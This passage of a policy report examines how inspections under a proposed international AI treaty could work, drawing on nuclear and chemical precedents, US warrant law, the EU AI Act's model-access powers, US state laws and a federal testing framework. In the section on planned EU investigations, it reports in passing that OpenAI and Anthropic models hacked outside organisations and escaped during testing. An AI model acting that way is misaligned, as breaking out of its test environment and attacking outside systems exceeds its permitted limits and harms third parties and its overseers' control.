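Both drafts, however, allow any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project to take "Protective Actions", which range from computer sabotage to military strikes. These are supposed to be a last resort, and other parties promise not to retaliate. No council has to approve them in advance. Under MIRI's version, the United States would therefore need China's permission to inspect a suspected Chinese data centre, but not to bomb it. The council reviews such actions afterwards, but because it decides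 by consensus, the government that attacked could block a finding against itself. Both countries would be safer if the rules made inspection at least as easy as attack.

The veto protects the United States and China from any growth in the agency's power over them, but other members get no such protection. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, and either could refuse or demand changes. Both governments could then receive the details of the run. If the two governments agreed, they could inspect any site in France or amend the treaty without a French vote. The draft's list of possible monitoring methods also includes chips that the council could switch off remotely if it could not verify compliance. For countries other than the United States and China, this arrangement meets nearly every part of the test for a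 tool of control.

### Alarms in place of accusers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want some inspections to start without a government making an accusation. Their proposed agency would monitor electricity use, chip exports, cloud computing patterns and data that companies volunteered. Unusual activity could trigger a visit. They argue that governments do not invoke formal challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally.

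Russia's protection of Syria fits that argument, but it can't be the whole explanation, since countries without such protection haven't faced a challenge inspection either. An automatic trigger would also address another cause, which is that a country requesting an inspection must publicly accuse another and risk retaliation. An inspection triggered by a meter reading would be less insulting and would leave the inspected country with no accuser to punish.

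If alarms triggered inspections, whoever set the alarm's threshold would gain the power to accuse. Suppose a country has 200 large data centres and the agency checks each one weekly. One false alarm in every 100 checks would produce two a week, enough to use up an annual cap of 20 visits in ten weeks. One in every 1,000 would produce about ten a year, which would fit within the cap. A cheat might still use up the visits by triggering alarms at innocent sites early in the year, or learn where the threshold is and stay just below it. A company could also set off an alarm without cheating, by launching a popular product.

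The first response to an alarm should probably be to ask the suspected government for an explanation. Under *CWC Treaty Article 09*, a government that asks for clarification and still has doubts after 60 days can request a special session of all the members. A large training run could be two-thirds finished by then. Both AI drafts give the suspected government five days to explain itself, which seems more realistic. If the explanation didn't resolve the doubts, a visit limited to counting chips and reading meters could follow automatically, while access to code would still need a vote. Governments would have to agree beforehand on the threshold for triggering this process and let outside experts test it, because an official who could secretly adjust it could send inspectors anywhere.

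### An "IAEA for AI"

In another model, the International Atomic Energy Agency itself can ask for access when it has doubts. In 1993 it asked to see two undeclared sites in North Korea, partly on the basis of American intelligence. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An agency can therefore have a legal right to inspect a site and still be unable to enter it.

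Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using access to chips to provide that pressure. Governments would first regulate their own AI companies. An international agency would then check those national systems and later try out inspections of data centres. Countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

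A threat to cut off chips avoids the need for a vote on each inspection, since a government that refused an inspection could lose its certificate. But the threat would work best against countries with no other way to get chips. China is building its own chip industry, and exporters that depend on American technology could hardly refuse to supply the United States. Belfield also expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase of a separate plan for the United States and its allies to train leading models together.

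*New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty that would require audits when a training run exceeds a set size. Government AI safety institutes from several countries would oversee audits of the model, the company's security and its management, and could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. Every company above the threshold would face the same audit, without anyone having to make an accusation. But because the institutes could pause development, they would be regulators as well as auditors, so companies would need a quick way to appeal.

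Krawec notes that critics often dismiss the nuclear comparison because the technology, enforcement and role of governments are so different. The nuclear agency's rights also vary by country, depending on the agreement each has signed.

### Rules for some countries

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers are exempt from this requirement and instead voluntarily open some civilian sites to inspection. This difference is a long-standing source of complaint, and India, which calls the treaty discriminatory, has always refused to join.

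The AI drafts are fairer in one respect, because their limits on training bind every member, including the United States and China. But Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded the proposed limit by mid-2025. Their owners could keep running them, but nobody could train a new model to compete. Most of the leading models are American or Chinese, so the treaty would preserve those countries' lead, much as the nuclear treaty preserved the lead of the five recognized nuclear powers. The advantage is smaller because anyone can download the weights of many of these models.

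Under both drafts, members would normally refuse to sell countries that did not join any AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would also need approval to sell these outsiders ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which go into phones, laptops and cars. Outsiders could still rent monitored AI chips in member countries, although the MIRI report suggests that members could end that too. Protective Actions would apply even to countries that had never signed. The argument for this is that one secret project anywhere could endanger everyone, and if that is true, a voluntary treaty would not be enough. But a government with no vote on the rules could then be attacked for breaking them.

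Taiwan would be an especially difficult case because it makes most AI chips but could hardly sign an agreement alongside China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and they suggest a similar one for AI. That precedent is useful, but Taiwan would have more at stake this time, because the council they propose could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, which would give China a say over Taiwan's most important industry.

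Smaller countries might also have little influence over the treaty's text. In the test-ban talks, the five nuclear powers made deals with one another on significant parts of verification, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). By 1996 the preamble was one of the few parts that states without nuclear weapons still hoped to influence. An AI treaty negotiated this way could still treat other countries better than MIRI's draft does, for example by giving any country under inspection a vote on its own case.

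### Could the inspectorate become oppressive?

An international body that could stop research anywhere would be a tempting target for capture. It would know where the chips were and who could use them, and a researcher who got into trouble with it would have nowhere else to go. Both drafts suggest embedding auditors in some research organisations and monitoring where certain researchers work. A footnote in each even invites governments to consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

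Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse these powers but think the present course is much more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would have unrivalled power, with little public oversight. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They also argue that shared control, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse.

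This comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is both close and controllable. The MIRI team doubts that anyone could control it, so its case rests mainly on preventing extinction. Someone who accepts that case can reasonably tolerate a lot of official power, but the case doesn't show that the agency needs every power in the draft. Shared control also protects people only when the governments sharing it disagree, and Washington and Beijing might both be willing to silence the same researcher.

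MIRI's version is somewhat gentler on researchers than the book's. It drops the monitoring of their whereabouts, lets their home government observe interviews, and restricts fewer kinds of research. But neither treaty has an end date. Under MIRI's version, either government could veto any relaxation, so one that benefited from the freeze could keep it in place long after the danger had passed. A fixed term that both had to renew would prevent this, but each might prepare to race as the deadline approached.

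### Paying the inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency that paid typical inspector salaries would struggle to hire people who could understand a training run, and those it hired might hope for jobs at the companies they inspected.

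Matching industry pay would be affordable. Paying 300 experts $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, about the price of renting 100,000 chips for six weeks at $3 per chip-hour. Persuading governments to pay inspectors several times what their own ministers earn would be harder. Borrowing staff from companies or intelligence agencies would be cheaper but would recreate the divided loyalties that the UN tried to remove when it reformed its inspectorate for Iraq.

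The chemical inspectorate also makes staff leave after seven years, which the Uppsala researchers blame for a loss of expertise. A limit stops officials from becoming entrenched, but it also forces them to think about their next employer. Longer contracts and a paid break before joining an AI company would probably work better for AI inspectors.

Funding also affects the inspectorate's independence. Under the book's draft, countries would share costs roughly as they do at the United Nations, which would make the United States and China the largest contributors. Under MIRI's version, the council's members would pay for everything. In either case, one government could weaken the inspectorate by paying late, so the inspectorate would need enough reserves to keep working for a year or two.

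### Penalties for abusive requests

The test-ban treaty has the clearest penalties for inspection requests that its council considers frivolous or abusive. The council can make the accuser pay for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, and remove it from the council for a time. The AI drafts let a government complain about how others apply the treaty, but the penalties they list, such as extra monitoring or giving up chips, are mostly for forbidden AI work. The Article XI commentary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that recommendations from that draft's council could go to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member could veto any action against itself.

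Making the accuser pay would compensate the company but might not deter a rich government, which could consider the money a small price for disrupting a rival's product launch. Losing the right to request inspections for a year would hurt more. The penalty should require evidence of bad faith, since an inspection requested in good faith can also turn up nothing. Judges from outside the council would have to decide whether to impose it, because under a two-government veto the accuser would otherwise have to vote for its own punishment.

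## What does national law let inspectors do inside a company?

A treaty can oblige a government to accept inspections, but the data centre or laboratory usually belongs to a company that is not a party to the treaty. Inspectors can normally enter only if the company agrees or national law requires it to let them in. A government that has passed such a law to carry out a treaty can also use it for its own purposes.

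### A chemical inspection in America

No country has asked for a challenge inspection in the United States, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has set out the rules for one in *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*. Once the OPCW announces a visit, the Bureau notifies the company and passes on the accusing country's evidence or reasons. The company has four hours to decide whether to consent.

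The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* lets a company refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason". If the company does refuse, the government has to ask a judge for a warrant, and the judge normally hears only the government's side. Once the law authorises an inspection, anyone who wilfully obstructs it commits an offence.

The need for a warrant comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. It allows warrants only with probable cause, and they must describe the place to search and the things to seize. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that even workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner turns them away. The government can get one for a routine inspection without evidence of wrongdoing by showing that it chose the business under a neutral plan. The Court has exempted a few closely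 regulated trades from the warrant rule, such as selling guns or liquor, but AI is not among them.

The chemical law makes the same distinction. For a routine inspection, the judge must promptly issue a warrant if the government shows, among other things, that the plant has to report its chemicals and that the OPCW selected it properly. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, so it must convince the judge that someone has probably broken the law. The warrant must list the areas, documents and computers that inspectors may examine.

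Random visits to declared data centres would fit the first procedure well. A challenge inspection would be harder to justify. A warehouse that uses 200 megawatts looks suspicious, but a legal data centre could use as much, so a judge might want more evidence, such as an employee's testimony. Congress would first have to make the forbidden training a crime, or there would be no offence to suspect. If China requested the inspection, American officials would have to present China's evidence to an American judge and argue that it was convincing, and they might not try very hard.

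Inside the plant, inspectors may look at anything related to compliance, including files and equipment. They may not see financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the treaty requires it. The regulation, like the treaty, requires them to work in the least intrusive manner that still gets the job done in time. Most of this would suit AI inspections, but an exemption for research data would withhold most of the records an inspector needs to understand a training run.

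The U.S. Code also controls who accompanies the inspectors. An FBI agent must join each team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Staff from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not come. This ban is a simple and effective limit on using inspections for other purposes, because a company that admits chemical inspectors need not fear that a pollution official will come with them. An AI law could exclude tax and immigration officials in the same way. The FBI agent is presumably there to watch for spies, but could hardly ignore evidence of another crime.

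### Two exceptions for the United States

Arms control specialists criticised two other provisions. One lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which would breach the treaty. The other forbids anyone to send samples collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory. The OPCW normally has at least two approved laboratories analyse a sample that leaves the site, and foreign governments are more likely to believe the result if neither laboratory belongs to the country under suspicion.

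The critics mainly worried that other members would copy these exceptions and that the United States could hardly object. Their worry seems right, especially about the president's power, because a country with something to hide could pass the same law and refuse any inspection that might expose it.

The ban on exporting samples is easier to defend, especially for AI, where the "sample" might be a copy of the model's weights. Banning copies from leaving the building would do little harm if both countries trusted the equipment that tested them there. Without such equipment, the inspected country's own experts would have to vouch for the evidence, as they do under the chemical law.

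### Who can look inside an AI company now

No treaty inspectors visit AI companies, but governments have begun to give their own officials access. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| | Who may see what | Purpose | How a company can object | Limit on reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission's AI Office and its experts may see models, code and weights | Checking compliance and investigating large-scale risks | It can go to the EU's Court of Justice after a decision | Officials must delete data they no longer need |
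| California, New York and Illinois | Officials receive incident reports, the public sees safety plans, and auditors will examine developers in Illinois from 2028 | Showing how companies handle severe risks | It can defend itself in court if the state seeks a penalty | California exempts incident reports from public records requests |
| US federal government | Agencies may test advanced models before release | Judging hacking ability and choosing early users | It can decline to take part | The detailed terms are secret |

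### Europe's power to examine a model

Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to demand information, ask for access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from sale. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it will use these powers where informal talks with a company are not enough.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office examine a model if it has too little information to judge whether the company is complying, or if it is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU. Each request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. Unlike American inspectors, who need a judge's permission if a company refuses, the AI Office doesn't need a judge's approval, but it relies on fines to get access rather than forcing its way in.

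Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access may include a model's source code and weights, the computers that host it and everything an employee can reach. Evaluators can also change the model's internal state during testing. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, had argued that writing such access into the regulation would help the Commission detect the dangers the AI Act is meant to address.

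One clause lets the Commission require a company to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. This is reasonable, since a company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass. But it may also leave the company with no record of what the evaluators copied. Much the same weakness let Washington withhold intercepts from UN inspectors in Iraq. A better arrangement would keep the logs under seal and let a court open them if the company alleged a leak. The regulation also sets no general rule that weights must stay on the company's premises, leaving the conditions to each decision.

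Confidentiality has stronger protection, at least in the text of the law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* reproduces the AI Act's rule that officials may request only strictly necessary data, must protect trade secrets, and must delete data they no longer need. But they may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality arrangement, so a company that showed its code to EU officials would also have to trust those regulators.

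Some critics think the rule protects companies too much. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that a company could often block access just by calling something a trade secret, while officials had to prove strict necessity. The 2026 regulation partly addresses this by letting the Commission, in formal proceedings, require a company to justify each claim of secrecy and treat the information as not confidential if the company doesn't.

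*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission must first set out its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

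The Court can also review other Commission decisions under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* shows. But going to court does not automatically suspend a decision, so the evaluators could finish their work before a judge ruled. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on an initial finding that the company broke the rules. This power could stop lawful business if the finding is wrong, although the EU has at least granted it openly and allowed an appeal.

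The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a company's AI. It must consider any contracts the experts have had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months, and the company may object to an expert. But an objection alone will remove an expert only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert is unsuitable. This high standard makes it hard for a company to reject good examiners one by one, as Iran did with nuclear inspectors, but it might also protect an expert with a less obvious conflict of interest.

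### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

In one of the EU's first moves, the Commission sent information requests in August to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Shortly before the requests, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people and that the Commission reserved the right to interview company staff during investigations.

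In October the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked outside organisations during tests. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

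The Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during testing, so lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The scope of the exemption also matters for any future limit on training, which happens before a model goes on sale. If it covers most laboratory work, Europe could have access to a finished model's weights and still be unable to check how the company made them.

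There is an obvious reason to investigate these two companies, so doing so doesn't look like favouritism towards European ones. But both companies disclosed the incidents themselves, and if disclosure leads to a large fine, other companies may disclose less. The Commission could reduce that risk by treating a prompt and complete report as grounds for a lower fine.

### What the American states require

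State laws mostly make companies report on themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. California can pass incident reports to the federal government, so a company in a dispute with Washington might hesitate over how much to report.

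New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

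These laws carry little risk of espionage or interference, because state officials see mainly what companies write for them. For the same reason, the laws would provide only weak evidence that a company had kept to a limit on training. The Illinois audits could be more useful, although an auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract may not investigate thoroughly.

The state laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would create federal rules and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

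### The secret federal framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creating a voluntary testing programme. Developers can give the federal government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. By its own terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing, and it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

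The director of the NSA decides which models the programme covers, using classified tests of the models' hacking ability. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. It has the expertise, but it also breaks into foreign computer systems and so has an obvious use for the models it judges. The order does call for limits on how the government uses what it receives, and for protection of companies' intellectual property.

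Outsiders can't tell how strong those limits are. The White House showed the finished framework to participating companies in August but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

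Keeping the test questions secret makes sense here, as it does in Europe. Withholding the rules on confidentiality, permitted use and the choice of partners is much harder to justify, because publishing them would not help attackers.

### Have governments misused these powers?

The evidence on favouritism is mostly about unequal information. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy helps the big companies that have read the rules, and notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. The choice of partners could matter even more, because a company that gets a powerful model early can find and fix its own security flaws before its competitors can fix theirs. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing partners. The government could therefore easily favour particular companies, but nobody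 has shown that it has.

Anthropic is the most serious documented case of pressure on a company. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk", citing national security, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by disabling both models entirely.

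The administration said it feared hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. After about two weeks it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities future models to test before release, and said it hoped this cooperation would become the basis for industry-wide rules.

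This record does not prove that the government was punishing Anthropic. The stated fear was plausible for models with strong hacking abilities, and the controls were brief. But the company had already quarrelled with the Pentagon, and Bove, citing Politico, adds that it had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government published no standard that outsiders could use to judge whether Fable was too dangerous in mid-June and safe enough at the end of the month. The promise of early access to future models followed the controls, but the timing alone does not show that officials imposed them to get it. If that was part of their purpose, they used a security power to extract a concession.

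The episode also shows that "voluntary" federal tests may leave companies little choice. A company can decline them, but the same government can stop it from selling its model to foreigners, and in this case that restriction made the model unavailable to everyone in practice. An AI agreement that relied on companies' consent to inspections would have the same weakness unless the law barred officials from retaliating against a company that asked for a warrant.

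The Pentagon dispute comes closest to a case of a government gaining a model for its own use, but it was about the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's models, not about a safety check. There is no public evidence that the NSA has kept a model it received for testing or used one in its operations. In Europe, before the new powers took effect, a Commission spokesman said it would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The AI Act would allow the Commission to get access for an evaluation, but not only because European agencies wanted help finding security flaws in their own networks. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, Agence Europe reported, so the Commission may not have needed to test that limit.

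The best protection against these abuses is probably to keep the people who test models separate from those who buy them, use them or set trade policy. The United States seems to be moving the other way. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be harmless, and IFP itself recommends that the centre advise senior officials directly, but advising officials is different from answering to them. If an AI agreement relied on national testing centres for its evidence, Beijing would have good reason to ask whether the American centre was advising officials or answering to them, and Washington would ask the same about the Chinese centre.
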